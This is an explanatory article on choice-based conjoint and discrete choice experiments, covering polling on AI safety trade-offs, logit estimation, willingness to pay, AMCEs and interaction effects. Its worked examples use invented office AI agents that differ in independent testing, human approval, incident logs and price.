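# Using choice-based conjoint experiments to measure how people weigh AI safety trade-offs

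## What a choice experiment asks that an opinion poll does not

A choice-based conjoint experiment is a survey in which people choose among complete options that differ on the same short list of features. The researcher infers how much each feature counts from many such choices, so respondents never have to state how important it is to them. Market researchers use the method to design and price products, health economists to learn which treatments patients would accept, and political scientists to study candidates and policies. In work on AI safety, the options may be AI systems that an office could buy or rules that a legislature could pass, and some features concern safety, such as whether an outside body has tested the system or whether a person must approve its actions.

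Researchers use choice experiments because ordinary polls don't show what people would give up for AI safety. When pollsters ask about safety on its own, most people are for it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for independent safety standards for AI companies at 86%. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, and eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping it under human control. But promoting technological innovation was on the same list of priorities, and respondents could call both very important. Their answers are therefore of little help to a legislator who must give up some of one to get more of the other.

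*AI Governance*, a survey by the AI policy nonprofit Fathom, tried to include the trade-offs that opinion polls often leave out. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, 2,036 people answered online between January 29 and February 4, 2026. They first rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, then rated principles stated with a drawback, such as accountability "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and finally chose between principles that might conflict. When the question included no trade-off, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) until the risks are clearer. Respondents split 49% to 41% when choosing between international coordination on AGI and full American control over the country's own course. Axios also reported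 that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control.

The drop from 47 to 34 is better evidence than the gap between 83 and 49, because the policy stays the same and a downside is added. The other gap compares two different policies, slowing down and coordinating with other countries, and a person may well want the United States to slow down on its own. Mentioning a downside does not always change people's answers. When the question mentioned slower innovation, 86% of Fathom's respondents still called verification important, and when it mentioned company liability, 87% said the same of accountability. Perhaps people want accountability almost regardless of the downside, or perhaps most respondents do not see company liability as a burden on themselves. The answers fit either reading because the question named one downside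 and did not say how large it would be.

Other polls that mention American leadership in AI have produced different results. Swartz (2026) reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when the question presented it as potentially ceding the lead to China. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, described a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were divided over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Fox News (2026) found that 51% favored coordinating with other countries on AI regulation and 49% favored acting independently. These results don't necessarily contradict one another, because the questions describe different safety benefits and different sacrifices.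 But since the questions differ in several ways at once, nobody can tell which difference explains the results.

The forced choices in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) come closer to what is needed. The institute, which polls on AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, and made most of its policy questions a choice between two approaches. Respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They preferred the same ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. In parallel questions about local data centers, 57% preferred a ban to a data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred the identically worded ban to a data center whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails. The two results don't conflict, because a voter who likes a regulated data center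 best and an unregulated one least will choose the ban in one pairing and reject it in the other. Support for a ban depends on the alternative, so pollsters need to specify one when they measure it.

The forced choices don't show which part of an option voters were choosing. The regulated data center option combined rules on safety, security and transparency with safeguards against extreme risks and measures to protect jobs, such as retraining workers. Any of these might account for the 19 points that the ban lost. The central question, as worded in full in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), has the same problem. One option requires developers to adopt safety measures and security standards, with guardrails against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. The other imposes no requirements on developers and also places all responsibility for illegal activity on users.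 A voter who chose the first may have cared about bioweapons, or may only have disliked the rule about users. Separating these reasons requires offering the parts of each option in different combinations.

### One choice task

Suppose an office wants to subscribe to an AI agent, a program that can send email, move files and place orders on its own. Agents on the market differ in four ways. A survey presents two of them to the office's buyer and asks which one they would choose.

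| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety test before release | Yes | No |
| Human approval of consequential actions | Yes | Yes |
| Published incident log | Yes | No |
| Monthly price | $60 | $40 |

The two-column question is a choice task. Each column is a profile, meaning one complete option. Each row is an attribute, a feature that varies between options, and the entries in a row are its levels. The first three attributes have two levels each (yes and no) and the price has three ($20, $40 and $60), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible profiles. Each respondent sees a handful of these in pairs, and different respondents see different pairs.

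In this example, we assume the buyers have the following utility, a number that is higher for profiles they like better. The figures are invented, so we know beforehand what such a survey should recover.

Utility = 0.8T + 1.0H + 0.4L − 0.5(T × H) − 0.04 × price in dollars

T is 1 if the agent has passed an independent test and 0 if not, and H and L are coded the same way for human approval and the incident log. A level's part-worth utility is the amount it adds to the value of a profile. The log adds 0.4, and each dollar subtracts 0.04. The T × H term is a two-factor interaction, the amount by which the value of two levels together differs from the sum of their separate values. It is negative because the two safeguards partly do the same job. An independent test is worth 0.8 to these buyers when nobody checks the agent's actions, but only 0.3 when somebody does.

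For Agent A the sum is 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.5 − 2.4 = −0.7, and for Agent B it is 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6. Only the difference between the sums matters, not their signs, so Agent B is slightly better. Leaving out only the interaction would change Agent A's sum to −0.2, and an analyst would wrongly predict that Agent A is chosen.

The main effect of an attribute is its effect without regard to the others, or averaged over them. In this example, if half of the profiles include human approval, the main effect of the test is 0.55. No profile matches that average, because the test is worth 0.8 without human approval and 0.3 with it. A poll would hide even more. If a pollster asked these invented buyers whether they favor independent testing, all of them would say yes, since the test adds something in every case. Yet once human approval is in place, none of them would pay $20 a month for the test, because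 the charge would lower the product's value to them by 0.8 and the test would raise it by only 0.3.

### Where the method came from

The word "conjoint" comes from mathematical psychology. In 1940, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that psychological attributes cannot be measured as length is, because nobody can lay two of them end to end and add them up. Luce and Tukey (1964) proved that such attributes can be measured without this kind of addition, provided certain conditions hold. The French economist Gérard Debreu had reached much the same theory in 1960. Suppose two attributes jointly determine a third thing, such as preference, and we can observe only how a person ranks the combinations. If the ranking meets the conditions, we can assign numbers to the levels of both attributes so that their sums reproduce the ranking.

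One of the conditions for additivity is that the order of two levels of one attribute must stay the same whatever the level of the other. The invented buyers break this condition when no profile includes the incident log and approval and price are treated as a single package. With no independent test, they prefer an agent with human approval at $60 (utility −1.4) to one without approval at $40 (−1.6). When both agents have the test, they prefer the one without approval (−0.8 against −1.1). No set of purely additive values can reproduce both choices. Luce and Tukey treated additivity as a hypothesis that a person's preferences might not satisfy.

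Green and Rao (1971) brought the idea into marketing, where it became conjoint analysis. Customers ranked or rated cards describing products, and the analyst estimated part-worth utilities from their answers. As the number of attributes grew, practitioners began using only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010) point out in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis* that nearly all published applications used designs so small that interactions were deliberately confounded with main effects, so the analyst had to assume additivity and could not check it. They add that estimates of what people would pay can differ greatly between a wrong additive model and a correct one with interactions.

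A separate line of work studied choices. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option has a value to a person that an observer cannot see, with one part the observer can explain and another that looks random. McFadden (1974) extended this idea from choices between two options to choices among any number, and derived from it the conditional logit, which is still the standard model of choice. Louviere and Woodworth (1983) combined the two traditions. They built options out of attributes according to an experimental plan, as in conjoint analysis, but had people choose among the options instead of rating them, and analyzed the choices with McFadden's kind of model.

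Political scientists adopted the method late and changed its basis. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) had a computer randomly set the level of every attribute in the profiles they showed respondents, such as pairs of imaginary immigrants seeking admission to the United States. They then compared how often respondents chose profiles with one level of an attribute and profiles with another. Because the levels are set at random, this comparison estimates a causal effect without assuming that respondents have a utility function. They named this effect the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when one level of an attribute replaces another, averaged over the other attributes.

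### Two names and a quarrel

Louviere and colleagues argue that a discrete choice experiment is not a kind of conjoint analysis. They describe conjoint measurement as a theory about the behavior of numbers. It doesn't account for error, although people's actual rankings generally violate at least one of its axioms. A discrete choice experiment rests on a theory of how people choose that includes error from the start. If one group of respondents answers less consistently than another, all its estimated utilities shrink, even if both groups want exactly the same things, and an analyst without a theory of error may mistake the shrinkage for a difference in preferences. The methods also differ in the options they can offer. A traditional conjoint study can ask people to rank three cars that none of them could afford, while a choice experiment has to include at least one option they could actually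 choose, often buying nothing.

The criticism is strong against studies that collect ratings and present the results as a measure of demand, but much weaker against studies in which people choose. Louviere and colleagues themselves say that many researchers who claim to do conjoint analysis are really running discrete choice experiments. By the time they wrote, the name was too widely used to withdraw. Health economists dropped "conjoint" in the late 1990s, while political scientists adopted it for choice experiments.

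Here "choice-based conjoint experiment" and "discrete choice experiment" both mean a survey in which people choose among profiles whose levels the researcher varies by design. "Conjoint analysis" alone means the older family of methods that includes ratings and rankings. Studies also differ in the quantity they estimate, and this difference needs to be kept clear. From the same answers about the invented office agents, an economist could report part-worth utilities and a political scientist could report AMCEs. The economist can include an interaction term for the test and human approval. The political scientist's AMCE for the test averages over agents with and without human approval, so it depends on how many of each the survey showed.

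## From choices to utilities

In the example of the two office agents, Agent B has a higher utility (−0.6) than Agent A (−0.7), but not every buyer would choose it. One buyer has an auditor who insists on a published log, another misreads the price, and a third likes the option on the left. To estimate part-worths from choices, an analyst needs a theory of why people who see the same two profiles choose differently.

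Thurstone's idea of a partly hidden value supplies one. The random utility model writes it as an equation for each option i:

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

V, the observed part of the utility U, is the sum of the part-worths of the option's levels, and ε is everything else. Building V from levels makes sense if people value products for their features. *Stated Choice Methods* (Louviere, Hensher and Swait, 2000) takes this idea from the economist Kelvin Lancaster. Each person chooses the option with the highest U, but the analyst knows only V, so they can predict only probabilities.

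Utilities are called "random" because the analyst cannot identify every factor behind a choice. Preferences would look random to a researcher even if consumers were perfectly deterministic, as Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999) point out in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, adds that two different assumptions lead to the same model. Either each person draws a new utility function for every choice, or people have fixed utility functions that differ and the researcher samples people at random. If 69 of 100 buyers choose a tested agent over an untested one, all 100 may be wavering, or 69 may firmly favor the test while 31 are indifferent or hostile to it. Distinguishing these explanations requires several choices per person and a model in which tastes differ between people.

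### The logit formula

Turning utilities into probabilities requires an assumption about how ε varies. The conditional logit assumes that each option's ε is an independent draw from the same extreme-value distribution, the Gumbel, in which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). Its density has a single peak and a longer tail on the right. (McFadden's article uses the name Weibull, which statisticians now reserve for a different distribution.)

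With two options the derivation is short. Suppose the random part of option 1 happens to equal t. The buyer then chooses option 1 if ε₂ is below t + V₁ − V₂, which has probability exp(−e^−(t + V₁ − V₂)). Since t could have been any number, we average this probability over all values of t, weighting each by the Gumbel density e⁻ᵗ exp(−e⁻ᵗ):

P(1) = ∫ e⁻ᵗ exp(−e⁻ᵗ × c) dt, where c = 1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂)

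Substituting s = e⁻ᵗ turns the integral into that of e^−cs from zero to infinity, which is 1/c. Hence

P(1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂))

With J options, the same steps give P(i) = e^Vᵢ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂ + … + e^V_J). Agent B's V is 0.1 higher than Agent A's, so the formula predicts that 52.5% of buyers choose Agent B.

The main attraction of Gumbel errors is that they give the integral a simple answer. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, also offers a reason to believe in them. The Gumbel distribution describes the largest of many random quantities, so it would fit if people judged an option by the best of many possible outcomes. McFadden reports that no other distribution of independent, identically distributed errors leads to the logit formula. Normally distributed errors give the probit model, which in 1976 was impractical to compute for more than a handful of options. With two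 options, the logit and probit curves are so similar that the choice between them rarely changes a conclusion.

AI developers also use the two-option formula to train reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers. They show people pairs of answers and fit the scores so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one people prefer. Each answer usually gets a single overall score, so there are no separate part-worths for caution and helpfulness.

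### Finding the part-worths

Now suppose that 100 buyers compare two agents that are alike in every respect except that one has passed an independent safety test. Neither agent asks for human approval. Sixty-nine buyers choose the tested agent. Call the part-worth of the test b. The formula gives each buyer a probability P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ) of choosing the tested agent, and the logarithm of the probability of the observed choices, the log-likelihood, is

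69 ln P + 31 ln(1 − P)

Maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the b that makes this number as large as possible.

| Candidate value of b | Predicted share for the tested agent | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −69.3 |
| 0.4 | 60% | −63.7 |
| 0.8 | 69% | −61.9 |
| 1.2 | 77% | −63.5 |

The log-likelihood peaks where the predicted share equals the observed one. Solving 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ) = 0.69 gives b = ln(69/31) = 0.80, the value we assumed for the invented buyers. The more sharply the log-likelihood falls on either side of the peak, the more precise the estimate. The standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.69 × 0.31), or 0.22, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 1.22. We can conclude from these 100 choices that buyers value the test, but the upper end of the interval is about three times the lower end.

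A real survey has several attributes, and the computer adjusts all their part-worths at once to maximize the log-likelihood. Each choice task adds to it the logarithm of the probability of the option the respondent chose. At the maximum, the number of tested agents that respondents chose equals the number the model predicts, and the same holds for every other level with its own part-worth. McFadden notes that the log-likelihood of the logit is strictly concave, so the computer can't get stuck on a false peak. Strict concavity requires that the attributes vary separately. If every tested agent also had a published log, no amount of data could separate the effects of the two attributes.

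If all 100 buyers had chosen the tested agent, ln(100/0) would be infinite and the computer would keep raising b without reaching a maximum. Another problem arises when each person answers several tasks. Their answers are not independent, since someone who distrusts AI companies distrusts them in every task. Researchers usually account for this by clustering the standard errors by respondent, which generally widens the confidence intervals.

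### What choices leave undetermined

The formula contains only the difference V₁ − V₂, so a choice between two agents cannot show whether buyers like both or dislike both.

If every agent in the survey asked for human approval, the part-worth of human approval would cancel out of every comparison, and the researcher could not estimate it. Facts about the respondent also cancel out. A buyer's age is the same whichever agent she picks, so it can enter the model only by changing the value she places on an attribute, for example if older buyers care more about the test.

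Scale is harder to notice because the analyst sees part-worths only relative to the spread of the random part. As Hensher and colleagues explain, the analyst estimates each part-worth multiplied by a constant, usually written λ, which is larger when the random part varies less. The analyst cannot separate λ from the part-worths using a single data set, so software sets λ to 1 and reports the product.

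Suppose the same 100 buyers answer again after reading a clear explanation of each attribute, and their choices become twice as consistent. All the estimated part-worths double. The test's part-worth rises from 0.8 to 1.6, and the share of buyers choosing the tested agent rises from 69% to 83%. But the buyers don't value the test any more than before relative to the other attributes, so its part-worth alone doesn't show how much they value it.

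### Willingness to pay

Ratios of part-worths avoid the problem of scale because λ cancels. The most useful ratio has price in the denominator.

Comparing the tested agent with the untested one isn't enough to measure trade-offs, because the tested agent is better in one respect and worse in none. Carson, Louviere and colleagues (1994) warn in *Experimental Analysis of Choice* that choices involving such a dominant option reveal nothing about trade-offs. They show only how large the value of the test is compared with the random part of utility, so the survey must also vary the price. Suppose that when two agents differ only by $20 a month, 69 of 100 buyers choose the cheaper one. The $20 is then worth ln(69/31) = 0.80 units of utility, or 0.04 per dollar.

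Willingness to pay is the price change that exactly offsets a change in another attribute. For the test, it is 0.8/0.04 = $20 a month. If the vendor charges $20 more for the tested agent, the two options have the same V and choices split evenly. The incident log, with a part-worth of 0.4, is worth $10 a month. Doubling the scale doubles both coefficients, so willingness to pay for the test is still 1.6/0.08 = $20, even though the share choosing the tested agent at equal prices rises from 69% to 83%.

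At a surcharge of $20, the observed reasons for and against the tested agent balance, so unobserved reasons decide the choice and buyers split evenly. This does not mean that half of them would pay exactly $20. The estimate is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, with the price coefficient in the denominator. Even if we knew the price coefficient exactly, the confidence interval for the test would run from about $9 to $31, and uncertainty about that coefficient widens it. When respondents hardly react to price, the denominator is near zero and estimated willingness to pay can be implausibly large.

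The calculation also assumes that each dollar matters equally, so that going from $20 to $40 lowers utility as much as going from $40 to $60. Researchers can check this by estimating a separate part-worth for each price. Estimates for prices outside the surveyed range are extrapolations. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) provides a fuller example. Its respondents, who included local government officials and private-sector employees, chose among three alternatives in each of twelve tasks. The researchers then used a model with a money term to compute how much each respondent would pay for each attribute.

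### Coding the levels

Since only differences count, the analyst must choose a zero point for each attribute, usually through dummy coding or effects coding. Dummy coding sets one level, the reference, to zero and measures the others relative to it, using a column of ones and zeros for every level except the reference. Effects coding measures each level relative to the average of the attribute's levels. It uses the same columns but puts −1 in all of them when a profile has the level without its own column, so that the attribute's part-worths add up to zero.

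For the invented buyers choosing among agents without human approval, the two codings give these part-worths:

| Level | Dummy coding | Effects coding |
|---|---|---|
| No independent test | 0 (reference) | −0.4 |
| Independent test | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| $20 a month | 0 (reference) | 0.8 |
| $40 a month | −0.8 | 0 |
| $60 a month | −1.6 | −0.8 |

Both columns describe the same preferences and predict the same choices. The gap between having and not having the test is 0.8 in each. But a reader who mistakes the effects-coded coefficient of 0.4 for the value of the test and divides it by 0.04 gets a willingness to pay of $10, half the correct figure. The coding matters more once the model includes an interaction term. The test's coefficient is then 0.8 with dummy coding, which is the test's value when there is no human approval, but with effects coding it is half of the test's average value of 0.55.

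Readers of published studies also need to know which level is the reference, because the same data can make a safety attribute's effect look large and positive if measured from the weakest level, or large and negative if measured from the strictest.

### The "neither" option

A buyer who must choose between Agents A and B cannot say that the office doesn't want either one. Many surveys therefore add a third option, "neither". Carson and colleagues say this option makes the task more like a real purchase and lets the researcher learn how many people would buy at all. Their example is someone who knows computers well from work and has strong opinions about brands, but doesn't want a computer at home. A forced choice would count this person as a customer.

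"Neither" has no test, log or price, so the analyst estimates its utility as a separate constant. Suppose it is −1.0, another invented number. The logit formula then predicts that 35% choose Agent A, 39% Agent B and 26% neither. If both vendors raise their prices by $20, the share choosing neither rises to 44%. In a forced choice, the same price rise would leave the shares unchanged because it lowers both agents' utilities by the same amount. The analyst therefore needs to include "neither" to estimate whether a costly safety rule would lead offices to choose no AI agent at all.

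In a survey about laws, "neither" would mean leaving the law as it is. A legislature can always do that, so there is a strong case for including the option, provided that the survey describes the current law. Otherwise respondents will each rely on their own idea of what the law is.

Carson and colleagues caution that respondents may choose the opt-out to avoid a difficult decision, in which case the constant measures fatigue as well as a lack of demand. Safety attributes are often unfamiliar and hard to weigh, so this risk seems greater here than for most consumer goods. One remedy is to ask respondents which agent they prefer and then, separately, whether they would buy it.

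### When a third option changes the odds

In the logit model, the odds between two options are e^(V₁ − V₂), regardless of what other options are available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is convenient because, as Betancourt shows, an analyst who knows the odds for a full set of options can work out the choice probabilities for any smaller set, and can add a new option by specifying its odds against the existing ones. A researcher can therefore ask people to choose between two agents at a time and use their answers to forecast choices in a market of ten.

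The forecast is wrong when some of the ten options are close substitutes. In McFadden's example, half of people choose a pony and half choose a bicycle. A shop then adds a second bicycle that differs only in color. People who wanted a pony still want one, so the pony should keep its half and each bicycle should get a quarter. But the logit must keep the odds between the pony and the first bicycle at one to one, so it predicts a third for each option.

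Something similar could easily happen with AI agents. Between Agents A and B, 47.5% of the invented buyers choose Agent A, which has the independent test. If another company starts selling a copy of Agent B under its own brand, the logit predicts that Agent A's share will fall to 31%. But if buyers regard the copy as the same product, Agent A's true share stays close to 47.5%, and Agent B and its copy divide the rest. A regulator relying on the logit forecast would conclude that many nearly identical untested agents drive tested ones out of the market, even though the formula predicts this whether or not buyers see the untested agents as different products.

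The problem comes from assuming that the random parts are independent. A buyer's unobserved reasons for liking Agent B apply equally to its copy. McFadden makes clear that replacing the Gumbel distribution with the normal does not help if the random parts remain independent. The simplest remedy is to leave near-duplicates out of the set. A nested logit groups similar options and allows their random parts to be correlated. This also suits the "neither" option, because someone whose preferred agent is removed is more likely to choose another agent than to buy none. Models that let tastes differ between people also relax the property.

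Researchers can't detect the problem from two-option surveys alone. Betancourt observes that inferring how people substitute between options requires choices from several different sets. A researcher who forecasts a larger market from choices between pairs alone is relying on an assumption they haven't tested.

### Why an AMCE is not a part-worth

Political scientists usually analyze the same kind of data with ordinary least squares instead. They regress a variable that is 1 if the respondent chose a profile and 0 if not on indicators for the attribute levels. Each level's coefficient estimates its AMCE. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about AI regulation, is a typical example. Its 14,239 respondents each judged nine pairs of proposals, and its AMCEs come from a linear regression with one reference level per attribute.

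In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto describe the AMCE as the change in the chance of choosing a profile when one level changes, taken as a weighted average over every combination of the other attributes and every opposing profile. Nobody could calculate this directly, but when levels are assigned at random, comparing how often respondents chose profiles with and without the level gives the same answer. If the survey of office agents draws all levels independently and with equal probability, the invented buyers choose 55.4% of tested agents and 44.6% of untested ones. The AMCE of the test is 10.7 percentage points.

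The AMCE requires fewer assumptions than a part-worth. The profiles must be random, earlier tasks must not affect later answers, and the order of the profiles on the screen must not matter. If these conditions hold, the AMCE correctly describes what respondents did on average, whether they maximized utility, followed a rule of thumb or rejected any agent above $40 without reading further. In addition to these conditions, the logit assumes that people choose the option with the highest utility, that the analyst has the right terms in V, and that the errors follow the assumed distribution. McFadden objected to using linear regression for choices because its estimates are very sensitive to a wrongly specified response curve. This objection matters when an analyst uses the regression to predict individual choices, but much less when the regression only compares the averages of randomly assigned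 groups.

But the AMCE is an average over opponents, so it depends on the mix of profiles in the survey. Adding 0.8 to an agent's utility raises its share from 50% to 69% against an equal opponent, but only from 90% to 95% against a weak one. If the survey offered prices of $20, $140 and $260, price would decide most choices, and the AMCE of the test would fall from 10.7 points to about 4, even though buyers would still pay the same amount for the test. Hainmueller and colleagues consider this dependence an advantage because researchers can set the mix of profiles to match the real world. That works well when the real mix is known, but it isn't known for AI rules that no country has yet adopted.

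Dividing one AMCE by another does not give an exchange rate either. In the original survey, the test is worth $20 to buyers on an agent without human approval and $7.50 on an agent with it. The test's AMCE is 10.7 points, and each extra dollar lowers the chance of choosing an agent by 0.8 points. Dividing the first by the second gives about $13, which falls between the two values because the survey contained equal numbers of both kinds of agent. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint study of AI in recruitment, reports AMCEs with the warning that differences between them "are not marginal rates of substitution", the economist's term for exchange rates between attributes.

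Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an AMCE can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference. For example, agents in a simpler survey might differ only in the test and the incident log. Sixty of 100 buyers choose mainly by the test and prefer an agent with a log only when the two agents are equal on the test. The other 40 fear that a log would expose their business and always avoid it if they can. The log raises the chance of selection by 25 percentage points among the 60 and lowers it by 50 points among the 40. The AMCE is 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50 = −5 points, although most buyers like the log.

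A logit with one set of part-worths for everybody would also give the log a negative value here, so using a logit doesn't by itself solve the problem of averaging over people who disagree. But a logit can be used to estimate how tastes vary and to express them in dollars, and one of the inventors of the AMCE now argues for doing so. In *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026) write that the dominant approach in political science leaves willingness to pay and the spread of preferences unexamined, even though randomized profiles are well suited to measuring them. They return to a random utility logit and use a neural network to let the part-worths vary with respondents' characteristics.

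## What it means for two safety attributes to interact

The invented buyers would pay $20 a month for an independent test when there is no human approval, but only $7.50 when there is, because their utility function includes the product term −0.5(T × H). This term lowers the value of having both safeguards by 0.5 and doesn't change the value of having only one.

With the log and the price held fixed, four agents are possible. Their utilities, measured from the agent with neither safeguard, are:

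| | No human approval | Human approval | Value of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No independent test | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Independent test | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Value of the test | 0.8 | 0.3 | |

The interaction is a difference between two differences. Approval lowers the value of the test from 0.8 to 0.3, and the test lowers the value of approval from 1.0 to 0.5. Both changes are −0.5, and they must be equal because they come from the same four numbers, so the estimate can't be used to tell which safeguard makes the other less useful. Estimating the interaction also requires all four agents. If a survey never included a tested agent without approval, the interaction would be aliased with the main effect of the test, meaning the two could not be separated using the data.

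In dollars, the interaction is −0.5/0.04 = −$12.50 a month. The test alone is worth $20 and approval alone $25, but together they are worth $32.50, not $45. If a vendor added up the separate values and charged $40 more for an agent with both safeguards than for one with neither, it would expect 55% of buyers to choose the safer agent, but only 43% would.

The dollar figure is also easier to compare between studies than the coefficient, which changes with scale and coding. With effects coding, for example, the same interaction has a coefficient of −0.125, a quarter of its dummy-coded value.

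A negative interaction means that the safeguards are substitutes, so having one makes the other less valuable. A positive interaction means that they are complements. Gentzkow (2006), in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, used the same double difference to study whether a newspaper's online edition replaces its printed one. He showed that, in a simple model with two goods that people can buy separately, the sign of this difference agrees with the usual economic definition, under which two goods are substitutes if raising the price of one increases demand for the other. If a vendor sold the two safeguards as optional extras and raised the price of the test, some of the invented buyers would switch to human approval. Even though the safeguards are substitutes, these buyers still prefer an agent with both if the second is cheap enough.

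### Two ways to define the interaction effect

When an agent either has or lacks a safeguard, "absent" is a natural baseline. Other attributes have no such level. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of human oversight, in which a person approves each decision, steps in on exceptions, or sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A survey could use these as the three levels of one attribute, but none is an obvious baseline.

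The choice of baseline matters for the usual measure of interaction, as Egami and Imai, in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, show. Let Y(a, b) be the average outcome when one attribute has level a and the other has level b, and let a₀ and b₀ be the baseline levels. The conventional average interaction effect is

Y(a, b) − Y(a₀, b) − Y(a, b₀) + Y(a₀, b₀)

This equals the combined effect of moving from the baseline to (a, b), minus the effect of each change made alone. Egami and Imai propose a different quantity, the average marginal interaction effect (AMIE):

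[Y(a, b) − Y(a₀, b₀)] − (average effect of a instead of a₀) − (average effect of b instead of b₀)

The AMIE averages each attribute's separate effect over all levels of the other attribute, weighted by how often those levels appear. Like the conventional definition, it subtracts the two separate effects from the combined effect, but the conventional definition measures each separate effect with the other attribute at its baseline.

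We can apply both to the invented buyers by treating utility as the outcome. With even randomization, each safeguard appears in half of the agents, so the average effect is 0.55 for the test and 0.75 for approval.

| Compared with neither safeguard | Combined effect | Conventional interaction | AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 − 0.55 = +0.25 |
| Approval only | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 − 0.75 = +0.25 |
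| Both | 1.3 | 1.3 − 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.5 | 1.3 − 0.55 − 0.75 = 0 |

The figures −0.5, +0.25 and 0 are consistent because they measure different things. The pair is worth 0.5 less than the sum of what each safeguard is worth alone. The test alone is worth 0.25 more than its average effect, because no other safeguard duplicates its work. The pair is worth the sum of the two average effects, because each average already includes half of the overlap. An analyst who looked only at the last figure would wrongly conclude that the safeguards don't interact. Egami and Imai prove that all the AMIEs are zero if and only if all the conventional effects are zero, so the analyst has to check every combination. The analyst can also recover the conventional effect from the AMIEs, as 0 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.5.

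Now suppose the analyst takes the agent with both safeguards as the baseline. The conventional effect is now −0.5 for "neither" and 0 for "both", whereas with the old baseline it was 0 for "neither" and −0.5 for "both". Their order has reversed even though the buyers are the same. The AMIEs are still +0.25 for each safeguard alone and 0 for the other two combinations. With "test only" as the baseline, all four AMIEs fall by 0.25, so the differences between them stay the same.

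The AMIE behaves this way because each combination has a fixed distance from the utility that the average effects alone would predict. For the invented buyers, the distance is +0.125 for an agent with one safeguard and −0.125 for an agent with both or neither. An AMIE is a combination's distance minus the baseline's distance, so changing the baseline shifts every AMIE by the same amount. For the conventional interaction effect, changing the baseline changes which separate effects the analyst subtracts, and the result is zero for every combination that shares a level with the new baseline.

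In exchange for this stability, the AMIE, like the AMCE, depends on the mix of profiles. If 80% of the agents had human approval, the average effect of the test would fall to 0.40. The AMIE of "test only" would rise to +0.40 and that of "both" to +0.15, while the conventional interaction would stay at −0.5.

For two safeguards that are each present or absent, the conventional effect is better because it converts directly into dollars. The AMIE is more useful for attributes with many levels. Egami and Imai applied it to Elizabeth Carlson's experiment in Uganda, in which 547 villagers chose between hypothetical presidential candidates. Each candidate had one of seven records, ranging from that of a village politician who had performed well to that of a businessman with no good record. Sharing the respondent's ethnicity raised a candidate's support by 5.3 percentage points on average. It raised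 support by 10.7 points for a member of parliament with a good record and by almost nothing for one without.

### Additive in utility, but not in probability

Suppose the two safeguards did not interact for the invented buyers, so that the test added 0.8 to an agent's utility with or without human approval. The buyers choose between the agent and a rival with a utility of 0, which is also the agent's utility when it has neither safeguard. Without approval, the test raises the agent's share of choices from 50.0% to 69.0%, a gain of 19.0 points. With approval, it raises the share from 73.1% to 85.8%, a gain of only 12.7 points. The safeguards therefore look like substitutes in choice probabilities even though they are additive in utility.

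The logit curve causes this difference. It is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%, so an agent that most buyers already choose has little left to gain. Against a much better rival, the agent starts near the bottom of the curve and the distortion reverses.

| Interaction in utility | Utility of the rival | Points added by the test without approval | Points added by the test with approval |
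|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19.0 | 12.7 |
| 0 | 3 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 19.0 | 5.5 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 3.5 |

In the second row, buyers with purely additive tastes seem to regard the safeguards as complements. The sign can also reverse, because if the interaction in utility were −0.2, the test would still add more against the stronger rival with approval (7.9 points) than without it (5.2 points).

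*Interaction terms in logit and probit models* (Ai and Norton, 2003) drew economists' attention to this problem. The interaction effect on the probability can have the opposite sign from the coefficient of the product term, and standard software did not calculate the effect's statistical significance. To find the effect for two yes-or-no attributes, an analyst has to compute the predicted probability of all four combinations and take the double difference. *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* (Norton, Wang and Ai) reports that a search of 13 economics journals found 72 articles published between 1980 and 2000 with interaction terms in such models, none of which interpreted the coefficient correctly.

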